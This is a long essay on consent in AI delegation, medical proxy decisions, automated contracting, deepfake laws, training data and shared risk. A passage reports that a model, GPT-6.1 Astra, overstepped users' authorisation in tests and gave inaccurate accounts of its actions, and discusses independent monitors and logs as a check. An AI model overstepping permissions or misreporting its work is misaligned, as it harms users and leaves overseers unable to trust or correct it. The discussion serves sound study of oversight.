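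*Expiry* ends a permission after a set time or when the task is over. It protects people who have forgotten what they allowed, and it is a useful backup for revocation. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if one agent has passed work to another, the second may not learn that the user has changed her mind. If her permission lapses after an hour, the second agent can't rely on it for long. But expiry can't undo what has already happened. If an agent gives a woman's address to a restaurant and the booking fails, the restaurant still has her address. Short limits also mean asking the user to renew permissions more often, so they make most sense for risky acts.

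A *hard stop* forbids the agent from doing something even if the user seems to have agreed to it. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, has a rule against sending a user's code or passwords to outsiders. A user who really wants to send them can still do it herself or leave automatic mode, so the rule restricts the agent more than her and is less paternalistic than it may look. It also protects her if she agrees carelessly, which none of the other remedies do well. The drawback is that a fixed rule blocks legitimate deliveries to a client as well as leaks, so designers should keep hard stops for acts that would be disastrous if the agent had misunderstood.

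The four remedies work best together. The woman's agent could buy washing powder under a standing permission that expires at the end of the year. It could ask her before buying a washing machine, because that costs more and she will care which one she gets. And it could have a hard stop against selling her house.

### Keeping to a permission

Clear written permissions seem to help. When Pochampally gave three models explicit rules about when to act and when to ask, they scored between 97.3% and 100%. But the test cases were mostly short and artificial, and an agent that can apply a rule in them may not follow it during a long, difficult task.

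OpenAI had planned an October 2026 release for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex work with less human help, but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation.

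The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to get the balance right. An agent that stops at the first obstacle isn't much use, but one that tries hard to finish may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

We can't compare Astra with the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the news reports don't include how often it overstepped. But the case shows why a formal consent record isn't enough. Even when the record is exact about what a woman has permitted, an agent can read it correctly and then do something else.

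Astra's inaccurate reports are also a reason not to follow *Anumati* in relying on logs that agents write themselves. Having a separate program enforce the limits and write the log would be safer. Anthropic's checking model already does part of this job. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved.

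A separate program works best for limits that a user can state precisely. It can easily stop an agent from spending more than £20 on washing powder, but it would have much more trouble stopping the agent from cancelling coffee with the user's sister in a tone the user would never have allowed.

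## May a machine predict, obtain or give consent for someone?

An agent that isn't sure what its user would allow can usually ask her. Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient, so they ask a relative what she would want. Some researchers think a computer could guess better than the relative. Others suggest that language models could explain operations to patients who are awake and record their agreement. An assistant that books a hotel for its user may also have to accept the hotel's terms for her.

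### How well do families know what patients want?

If an American patient can't decide about her treatment and hasn't named a proxy, most states choose one from a list of relatives. The proxy should decide as the patient would have, a standard called *substituted judgment*. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, this standard combines a factual question about what she would have chosen with a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A machine could help only with the factual question.

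Researchers test proxies by asking patients what they would want in imaginary situations, then asking each proxy to guess the patient's answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and probably won't wake up, and the question is whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe their review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. In several studies, doctors did worse than proxies.

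A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%. It includes a study of 50 pairs of patients and proxies, in which proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew* reports that the only apparent effect of such discussions is to make proxies less likely to say they don't know, so they may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

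High accuracy percentages can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their proxies guessed correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Across four scenarios, the proxies were right in 76.5% of cases, but their kappa scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

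### Predicting from data

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will recover the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Otherwise, it predicts that she doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with proxies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%. Most of these scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the proxies did better than their usual 68%. Even so, people who knew the patient did no better than a rule that considered only her medical condition.

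In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want. The predictor would then estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from the answers of people similar to her in traits such as age, education and religion.

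Critics objected that a decision about a patient should depend on her own values, not on those of people like her. In reply, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a language model further trained on material about the individual patient, which could include her emails, health records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires.

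A personalised predictor could also give reasons that her family could examine. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues quote the example of John, who wrote to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke. John said he would never want to be kept alive like that.

John's family would find the email useful, but they could read it without a prediction. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) proposes using AI to find the patient's own words instead. This seems safer when such words exist, because his family can judge whether he was serious but can't easily check how a model combined ten thousand of his messages. If he never wrote anything relevant, they may still want a prediction.

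By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the nearest thing to a test. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build three models that predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information hospitals are likely to have, and the third added more about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time on people whose answers it hadn't used in training.

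This is encouraging, but the models answered only one question, and how impressive 70.6% is depends on what share of people want resuscitation. If 65% do, a rule that always predicts "yes" is right 65% of the time. The models also didn't learn from anyone's emails, so we can infer little about whether learning from them would help.

Testing a predictor on real patients is even harder. An unconscious patient can't confirm the prediction, and if doctors act on it by withholding treatment, she may die. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her preferences. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients' preferences changed unpredictably.

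Families seem willing to use patient preference predictors as long as the family stays in charge. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients, 21 of whom supported using predictors. But many thought the proxy should decide how to use the prediction, and some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny people expensive care.

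### Is a correct prediction a permission?

Even if a predictor were always right, the patient still wouldn't have agreed to anything. Starke and Jox, two critics of the personalised predictor, argue that respecting her autonomy also requires understanding her reasons, which comes from knowing her as a person.

Earp and colleagues reply that we can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment in a coma without knowing why he has it. That is true if he told us his wish, because his statement gives us a reason to respect it. If we only predict the wish, we don't have that reason.

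*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* makes a better reply. If autonomy means making one's own decision, a relative's guess doesn't provide it either, so this objection to predictors applies equally to asking the next of kin. The objection is weaker against a proxy the patient chose herself, because she used her own authority to decide who would speak for her.

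Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they would prefer a proxy or a computer predictor to decide for them. A predictor could also draft a patient's instructions while she is well, an idea Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style. She could then correct and approve the draft. Doctors would be following her instructions, so it wouldn't matter much that a computer wrote the first version.

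### When hypothetical consent matters

Most patients won't do either of these things, so we still need to know whether what they would have said matters. Enoch (2017) considers two objections to the view that it does in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*.

A person uses their power to permit something only by actually consenting. A patient who would have consented hasn't done so, just as a runner who would have won if she hadn't fallen doesn't get the medal.

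The second is that hypothetical consent seems redundant. Suppose an unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it because she wants to live. The objection goes like this:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent to it because she wants to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
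4. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to live.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch is willing to accept the argument as far as the fourth step but denies that the fifth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility in water. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble, but a biologist may only need to know that it is soluble. Similarly, the woman might agree because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, but a doctor may only need to know that she would agree.

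He also imagines a second unconscious woman, a Christian Scientist whose religion commits her to refusing blood. Survival would be just as good for her as for the first, and neither woman has consented or refused. Yet transfusing one seems morally different from transfusing the other, and the natural explanation is that only the first would have agreed.

Enoch explains this by separating two concerns that people call autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say. *Non-alienation* means, roughly, that what happens in a person's life fits her deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty.

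This supports using a predictor for the woman who simply wants to live. She can't exercise her sovereignty while she is unconscious, and the doctors aren't overriding any decision she has made. They can still try to treat her in line with her commitments, and a prediction is evidence of what those are. But it doesn't give them permission, and they should ignore it if they find she left instructions.

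A predictor based on the general population might get the Christian Scientist's case wrong, because few people share her objection to blood. A personalised predictor with access to her letters would probably do better. Doctors need better evidence before withholding urgent treatment than before starting it, because if the prediction is wrong, they may be able to stop treatment later but can't reverse her death.

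Suppose a woman with failing kidneys is awake, has decision-making capacity and refuses dialysis. A predictor gives a 95% chance that she will be glad in a year if her doctors treat her anyway. They still may not treat her, because she has the final say and has refused. This would be true even if the chance were 100%, just as a surgeon may not reshape a man's nose against his instructions even if the man will end up loving it.

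The prediction is about how she will feel after the treatment, not about hypothetical consent, and the treatment may itself change her views. Her present commitments may be firmly against dialysis, so forcing it on her could also fail to respect non-alienation.

Enoch also describes a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unstable. A bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back, which may be permissible because the man would have agreed if he had known about the bridge. The doctors' case is different because they can talk to their patient, while the bystander has no time to explain the danger. They can tell her that most people like her are glad to have had dialysis, ask what she fears about it and offer her a trial period. If she still refuses, they have to accept her decision.

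### Letting a chatbot explain the operation

Patients who can decide for themselves still need someone to explain the options. In British hospitals, a surgeon usually discusses them with the patient, then often leaves a junior doctor to go through the details of the operation and get a signature. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving the second conversation to a language model.

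Jane, an imaginary patient, wants her fallopian tubes closed so that she can't become pregnant again. In the weeks before the operation, she can put questions to an app whenever she likes. Her surgeon receives a transcript and briefly confirms her consent on the day.

The proposal looks better when compared with current practice. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In an Irish study, 73.3% of surgical interns had never had a senior colleague supervise them while they took consent. Patients often have the consent conversation on the morning of surgery, when they have little time to think.

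But the sample conversation with Jane shows what can go wrong. The app's first explanation leaves pain out of the risks. The app also tells her that the operation won't affect her periods, though it later says only that most women notice no change. When Jane says she is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner, the app replies that the decision should be primarily hers and suggests a thorough discussion with him. That is sensible for most couples, but a careful doctor would first ask her in private whether he was putting pressure on her.

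Allen and colleagues wouldn't expect the app to assess whether Jane has the capacity to consent or is doing so voluntarily. They point out that junior doctors don't usually assess this formally either. But a junior doctor in the room might notice that Jane looks frightened.

There is little evidence about whether patients understand more after talking to a chatbot. In research that Allen and colleagues review, people spent longer on the consent process when they used one, and their knowledge and satisfaction remained high. Another chatbot, Gia, cut the time between referral and consent by 11 days. These results are promising, but Gia handled consent for genomic research, not surgery. In 2023, Allen and colleagues still listed a comparison between chatbots and junior doctors as missing evidence.

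In a newer randomised trial, *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) gave patients with advanced cancer advice about resuscitation from either a model or clinicians. They conclude that the model's advice influenced patients' preferences no less effectively than the clinicians' did. But this doesn't show how good the advice was, since misleading advice might change a patient's preference a lot and good advice might leave it unchanged. To find out whether the model helps people consent, researchers would have to test what the patients understood.

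A model's influence is also a reason for caution. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on treatment decisions and found that some recommended more aggressive treatment by default than others. If a hospital switched to a different model supplier, its patients might get more encouragement to have surgery without any doctor having decided on that change.

### Who answers for the chatbot's mistakes?

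Suppose the app leaves out a serious risk, Jane agrees to the operation, and that harm occurs. Allen and colleagues think the treating doctor should remain ultimately responsible, as when a junior colleague obtains consent. Developers should share liability if flaws in their software harm a patient. The app can't be responsible because, unlike a junior doctor, it has no professional duty to recognise the limits of its competence, and nobody can discipline it for exceeding them.

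This arrangement is fair only if the surgeon can find the mistakes. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system needs enough information to understand the situation, the power and authority to intervene, and a procedure for doing so. A surgeon who receives a long transcript while the operating team is waiting has the authority but may not have time to read it, and if she reads it all, the app might not save her much time.

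The surgeon could ask Jane to explain the operation and its main risks in her own words, then ask whether she still wants it. This takes longer than confirming a signature but is a better check than the transcript, which shows only what the app told Jane. The app could still help by giving her weeks to think of questions.

The rules for delegation also vary between countries. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a neurosurgeon had to inform his patient himself rather than leave it to an assistant, so surgeons there probably couldn't leave it to an app either. In the EU, an injured patient may have a claim against the app's maker without having to prove carelessness, because the revised product liability rules can treat software as a product.

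### An assistant that accepts the terms

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to book a hotel room in Lisbon for under £150 a night. It finds one, accepts the hotel's terms and pays. She never sees the terms, and the hotel's computer confirms the booking without any employee looking at it.

This is a contract even though nobody on either side was thinking about it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly all American states have adopted, allows programs to form contracts with each other even if no person reviews what they do. The law treats the assistant as the woman's tool, not as a person who could owe the hotel money.

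In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Under it, the two sides can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The woman uses her assistant to book hotels, so the booking is attributed to her.

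The model law makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the hotel can't rely on an action by the assistant if the woman couldn't reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The hotel ought to realise something has gone wrong if a fault makes the assistant book ninety rooms for one guest. But it has no way of knowing if the assistant books the wrong weekend, so she probably has to pay for that mistake.

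This rule resembles the objective theory of contract. It is fair to the hotel, since the woman chose to use an assistant and the hotel can't see her instructions.

It doesn't settle whether she can recover her money from whoever caused the mistake. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent may combine a model from one company with tools and data from several others. European law assigns duties to roles such as "provider" and "deployer", which don't match this arrangement neatly. If a faulty calendar tool caused the wrong booking, another company may hold the records she needs to prove it. Detailed records would help her, but they could also reveal a lot about her private life.

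### Does "handle it for me" cover every term?

The woman may be bound by the hotel's terms without having given informed consent to them. A defender of assistants could say that she is no worse off than before, since hardly anyone reads the terms. Her assistant can at least read all of them. If she had sent it to join NameDrop, it could have found the clause about passing messages to employers and warned her.

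But if the assistant reads the clause and accepts it without telling her, she still doesn't know about it. The better argument is that she doesn't need to know about every clause. Like Llewellyn's blanket assent, her request for a hotel room reasonably covers a fee for late cancellation, but not permission for the hotel to sell a copy of her passport, even if the assistant read that clause carefully before accepting it.

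She also has to be able to trust the assistant, as one would trust the friend in Barnett's sealed envelope example. It might deserve that trust if it worked only for her. If its maker earns a commission from hotels, the maker may have a reason to let it overlook bad terms, and she should know this before she delegates anything.

General delegation works worst for personal data. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, so "accept whatever you need to" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify a company or a purpose. A narrower instruction, such as "hotels I book may email me offers until the end of the year", would come closer to meeting that standard. Even then, the assistant should tell the user which company is asking before it agrees.

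She can delegate refusals much more freely. She doesn't need to know who wants to track her, or why, to say no, so she can just tell the assistant to refuse all tracking. If it refuses something she would have liked, it can usually accept later, but it can't make a company forget what the company has already learned about her. Designers could therefore let assistants refuse on general instructions but require more specific instructions for consent.

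Some decisions shouldn't be delegated while the person can make them herself. An assistant that knows a woman's whole medical history could help her compare two operations, but a surgeon shouldn't operate on her just because the assistant has accepted the hospital's consent form. She might let a dating assistant arrange dinner with a man, and she might have to pay the restaurant if she didn't turn up. But if the assistant also told him that he could kiss her, he would still have to ask her.

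## Whose consent is needed when a decision affects other people?

A man gives an image system a photograph of a colleague at the beach and asks it to remove her swimsuit. The system normally does what its user asks, but this picture would wrong his colleague, and he can't give permission on her behalf.

The system usually can't ask her. It receives a photograph and an instruction, which would be the same if she were sitting beside him and had suggested the edit herself. If he adds that she doesn't mind, the system has only his word for it. Even a user who claims to be the woman may have copied the photograph from her page.

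Most edits to a picture of someone don't need that person's permission. A woman who brightens a picture of her brother's wedding doesn't wrong him, even if she never asks. So a system has to work out whether an edit gives the person in the picture grounds for complaint before it checks whether they agreed to it.

### The Grok affair

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added a picture-editing tool to its chatbot, Grok. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, describe an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls, made and shared directly on X. The Record's *European Council includes nudification ban AI Act* and Euronews (2026) put the number of images in the millions. The fakes also included non-nude images, such as some of the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini (UA.News, *EU ban on sexualized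 deepfakes takes effect*).

A woman who posts a holiday photograph on X lets other people look at it and perhaps pass it on. No convention treats this as agreeing to be undressed, so she hasn't tacitly consented to it.

European regulators began investigating X almost immediately under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), X announced new limits on the tool, and several countries restricted access to X.

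### Laws on synthetic intimate images

The affair also helped change the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires consent to meet the GDPR's four conditions and to be explicit. The person must also consent to "that generation or manipulation", so a woman who agreed to one nude picture has not agreed to another.

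A separate ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent. It exempts only people with a defence under national law, such as authorities who need the material for a prosecution. A child can't validly consent to such an image, and a parent can't consent on the child's behalf.

The law's preamble, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, explains how the bans apply to less obvious cases:

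| What someone asks a system to make | Does the subject's consent decide whether the ban applies? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of an adult colleague | Yes |
| A picture of her in a bikini | No, the ban doesn't cover it if no intimate parts show |
| An intimate photograph of her with a new background | No, because the edit doesn't expose any more of her |
| A sexual image of a child | No, the ban applies whatever anyone has agreed to |
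| An intimate medical image of an unconscious patient | No, doctors may exceptionally make one to diagnose or treat her |

The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover the pictures of Busch, although they were part of the scandal that led to it. Limiting a ban to pictures of intimate parts makes it easy to apply, but a fake picture can humiliate someone without showing intimate parts.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, of an identifiable adult without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The removal duty took effect only in May 2026, months after the Grok affair began.

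The American law covers publishing images, while the European ban mainly covers the systems that make them. A company may not sell a system in the EU if its purpose is to make these images without consent. It also may not sell a general image tool that people could foreseeably use to make them repeatedly, unless the tool has reasonable safeguards. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, points out that a system isn't banned merely because it can make such images. But a company that relied only on terms of use forbidding misuse would find it hard to show that its safeguards were adequate.

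People who use a system break the European ban only if they intend to make forbidden material. A clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts private people acting for purely personal reasons from the Act's duties for users. So if the man makes a nude picture of his colleague and keeps it on his phone, neither law applies to him directly. He may be breaking other laws, and he wrongs her even if she never finds out.

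### Proving that she agreed

An app that makes intimate pictures with the subject's consent needs a reliable way to collect that consent and prove it later. It could send her a link and compare her face with the one in the photograph. But she would also have to consent to the use of her biometric data, and the check wouldn't reveal whether her boyfriend was threatening to hit her if she refused.

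A company that runs a general image tool can more simply block all realistic nudes of real people. An adult who wants such a picture of herself would lose something, but far less than a woman whose picture the tool mistakenly made without her consent. A law that depends on consent can therefore lead a company to block these pictures even when the person consents.

Attack of the Fanboy reports that, if the image already exists, the researcher Silvia Semenzin thinks whoever created or shared it should have to show whether the subject agreed to it. Semenzin seems right, because the creator or sharer can ask beforehand and keep the answer, while the subject would have to prove that she never said yes.

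The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. But enforcement began slowly. UA.News reports that a German think tank found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce it.

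### Agreeing to train a model

A person can look at an edited photograph and say whether she objects to it. It is harder for her to decide whether a company may train a model on her photographs, voice or writing, because nobody can show her everything the model will produce.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that ordinary consent depends on specificity, foreseeability and reversibility. A patient agrees to a particular operation, has a rough idea of how it may turn out, and can usually change her mind. They think none of these conditions holds when a model can make endless new things out of someone's data.

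One example is an actor who records her voice so that a company can train a model to narrate audiobooks. She has agreed to that use, but the same model could make her voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. She can't foresee every sentence it might speak, especially if other companies adapt it later. If she changes her mind, the company can delete her recordings, but the model has already learned from them.

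Consent can be valid even when the person giving it can't foresee every result. Like a biobank donor, the actor could permit uses that nobody has planned yet, such as any future audiobook, and still forbid political endorsements. The risk is that the company can't keep the model within that limit, or that it will license the model to someone who doesn't try.

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has negotiated agreements with two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. Actors can opt in or out and have some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how much the agreements will protect actors, but a union can at least negotiate limits that an actor alone might not get.

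A woman whose gardening blog is one of billions of documents in a training set is in a different position. If a model gives slightly better advice about roses because of her blog, that advice doesn't seem to wrong her. She may still object that the company copied her work without asking or paying. She can decide whether she minds the copying without foreseeing every answer the model will give. If the model imitates her style and someone publishes the result under her name, she has the same complaint as the actor.

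Many people never get a chance to refuse. Clearview AI took billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a facial recognition tool that police now use widely. It didn't ask the people in the photographs for consent, so clearer consent forms wouldn't have helped them.

Reversibility is a more serious problem than foreseeability. Retraining a large model whenever somebody withdraws would be very expensive. A method called SISA reduces the cost by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, one person's withdrawal means redoing about a twentieth of the training. But if 20 people withdraw and each person's data is in a different part, the company may have to redo nearly all of it. Retraining also can't recall a fake recording that is already circulating.

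Permission can be valid even if it can't be taken back, as when someone donates a kidney, but the GDPR requires that people be able to withdraw their consent. If a company can't remove what a model has learned from someone's data, it shouldn't tell her she can change her mind. It needs another legal ground for using her data, or it should leave the data out.

Pistilli and Trevelin want companies to bear more responsibility. They draw on Catherine Flick's proposal to think of consent as waiving particular expectations about how others will behave. For example, a company might start with a rule against imitating any real person's voice, and an actor could waive that rule for audiobooks. This is more practical than asking her to approve everything a model might do, because she only has to understand the exception she is making.

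### When a machine decides about a loan

Consenting to the use of data can also limit a person's later choices, which Pistilli and Trevelin call the "autonomy trap". A woman who lets a bank study her financial history may help it build the system that later refuses her a loan. The system may also refuse her neighbour, who never agreed to anything, because his finances resemble those of people who didn't repay.

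Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes on its own if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing an online credit application or rejecting a job applicant. A firm can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Explicit consent requires an express statement, so carrying on with the application isn't enough. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

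Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans and turns away anyone who won't agree to this. By Wertheimer's test, the bank isn't coercing an applicant, because it doesn't owe her a loan and turning her away leaves her no worse off than before. But if she badly needs the money, we can infer very little from her agreement about whether she accepts being judged by a program.

The GDPR is stricter than Wertheimer here, because it requires that the loan applicant be able to refuse without suffering for it. The bank could make that possible by having an employee consider her application on the same terms within a few days, and an employer could do the same for job applicants. If refusing means losing any chance of the loan or the job, it would be more honest not to call the applicant's agreement consent.

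The bank may not need her consent if it can show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. The European Commission has proposed clarifying that a firm can meet Article 22's conditions even when a human could have made the decision. For many applicants, the right to have a human review the decision will therefore matter more than the right to withhold consent.

An applicant's consent also can't make the system fair to other people. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a financial agent designed for efficiency may treat rich and poor customers differently, even if nobody intended it to. The applicant can't discover this from her own result, because someone would have to compare the system's decisions across many people.

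### Five people in one photograph

Sometimes several people have a claim over the same thing. Suppose Alice wants her agent to post a photograph of herself and four friends. A program that allows for a single owner, like that of Apeiron and colleagues, would ask only the picture's owner for consent.

The agent could instead use one of three rules. Under *unanimity*, it posts the picture only if all five people agree. Under *majority rule*, it needs at least three to agree. The third rule is to ask everyone how the post would affect them and give a *veto* to the person with the most to lose.

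Imagine that there are two pictures. One shows the friends in the street where Eve lives, and her violent former husband is looking for her. The other shows them on a distant beach. Dan dislikes his haircut in both. The table gives each person's gain or loss if Alice posts the picture, on an invented scale:

| | Alice | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Street picture** | +4 | +3 | +2 | −1 | −20 | −12 |
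| **Beach picture** | +4 | +3 | +2 | −1 | +1 | +9 |

If everyone votes according to these numbers, majority rule allows both pictures, and Eve loses the vote on the street picture three to two. Requiring unanimity protects her, but it also lets Dan block the beach picture because of his hair.

Giving a veto only to the person with the most to lose, who is Dan in the beach example, produces exactly the same results as requiring unanimity. If anyone would lose something, the person who would lose the most is unwilling, and if that person is willing, so is everyone else.

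The veto is useful only if it requires a serious loss, such as 5 or more. Eve can then block the street picture, but Dan can't block the one on the beach. This rule alone would let Alice post a picture that all four of her friends mildly disliked, so her agent should also require a majority.

In practice the agent can't see these numbers. Dan might exaggerate how much he hates his haircut. If the agent demands reasons, Eve may have to tell her friends about her former husband. For a holiday picture, the agent should probably accept any objection without asking why, because Alice loses little by leaving the picture out or cropping someone from it. A more demanding test makes sense if one person's refusal would seriously harm the others, as when five people own a house and one of them won't allow repairs to the roof.

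Eve's friends cannot consent for her by majority vote, even if voting is convenient. If she has a claim that they not reveal where she lives, only she can waive it, even if three other people vote to reveal it. Voting works better when nobody has a claim like this, such as when the friends are choosing one of ten harmless pictures. It also works better if the friends agreed beforehand to accept the result, though Eve should still be able to change her mind about her address.

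### Risks that fall on everyone

Alice's agent can send four messages and wait for the answers. A company that wants to run driverless cars in a city can ask its passengers to accept its terms, but its cars will also drive past people who have never heard of those terms.

Getting everyone's agreement is practically impossible when a decision affects many people. If each person independently has a probability *p* of agreeing, the probability that all *n* people agree is *pⁿ*. For five friends who are each 90% likely to agree, this is about 59%. For 10,000 residents who are each 99.9% likely to agree, it is about one in 22,000.

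If everyone exposed to a risk could veto it, almost nothing would be permitted. Nobody could drive to work, heat a house with a wood fire or fly a plane over a village. The last person to agree could also demand a large payment for her permission, even if she didn't mind the risk.

A veto also favours whatever people are already doing. Pedestrians never individually agreed to human drivers either. If driverless cars would kill fewer people, someone who blocks them leaves her neighbours exposed to a greater risk that they haven't consented to.

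Public health measures raise the same problem. A town that adds fluoride to its water to protect people's teeth can't easily leave it out for one house. Giving one resident a veto would let her decide for everyone who wants the fluoride, but without a veto she has to drink it or find other water.

### What could replace a veto?

The main alternatives are democratic authorisation, hypothetical agreement and a fair distribution of risk, which can lead to different conclusions. For example, the council of an imaginary city of a million people is deciding whether to replace all human drivers with driverless cars, which recognise most pedestrians very well but are worse at recognising people in wheelchairs.

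| | Number of people | Yearly risk of death from human drivers | Yearly risk of death from driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wheelchair users** | 10,000 | 10 in a million | 20 in a million |
| **Everyone else** | 990,000 | 10 in a million | 4 in a million |

The cars would cut the expected number of deaths from ten a year to about four. They would also double the risk to wheelchair users, adding about one death among them every ten years.

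Under *democratic authorisation*, an elected council decides. Residents can argue about the cars beforehand and vote the council out afterwards, which they couldn't do if the company decided alone. But 99% of residents gain from the cars, so wheelchair users could easily lose every vote.

*Hypothetical agreement* depends on what we imagine people knowing. Wheelchair users who know their own risk have a good reason to refuse. In the first contract that Donaldson and Dunfee imagine for business, people don't know such facts about themselves. If nobody here knew whether they used a wheelchair, each person would expect their risk to fall from 10 to about 4 in a million, and they would probably all agree. A woman in a wheelchair can fairly reply that she does know, and that she has to cross the road.

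A *fair distribution of risk* gives her complaint more weight. The council could keep the cars off the roads until they recognise wheelchairs properly. If that takes a month, it is surely worth waiting. If it takes ten years, about 58 people would die because of the delay, and a smaller measure might be better, such as keeping the cars off the streets that wheelchair users cross most often.

The council should probably combine these ideas. It should decide in public, and it shouldn't let the cars make a minority's streets more dangerous if it can reasonably avoid it. Imagining that nobody knows who uses a wheelchair can help the council check its bias, but it doesn't show that a real wheelchair user has no grounds for complaint.

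### Is any of this consent?

One can object that these alternatives replace consent rather than extend it. A woman who votes against the cars has refused, and her neighbours' votes don't turn her refusal into consent. The claim that she consents by staying in the city is open to Hume's objection about the man on the ship. And hypothetical agreement, as Enoch explains, doesn't give her the final say.

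The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that using the cars is wrong. People need consent only for things that would otherwise wrong someone. A careful driver doesn't wrong the pedestrians he passes, despite the tiny chance that he will hit one. If a risk is small and fairly shared, and comes from something that benefits nearly everyone, imposing it may not wrong anyone, and so may not require consent. This argument is less convincing if a company tests an unreliable car on public roads to get ahead of its competitors, because residents then bear the risk mainly for the company's benefit.

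We still shouldn't call this consent, because a company could then use it to avoid compensating a pedestrian injured by one of its driverless cars. She didn't accept the risk when the council approved the cars, and whatever made it permissible to expose her to that risk doesn't excuse the company from compensating her.

Individual consent is also still possible for many public health measures. A town may have to make one decision about its water supply, but a nurse can ask each person before giving an injection, and a vote by the residents can't authorize her to inject someone who refuses. On the Nuffield Council's intervention ladder, taking away people's choice needs stronger reasons than giving them information.

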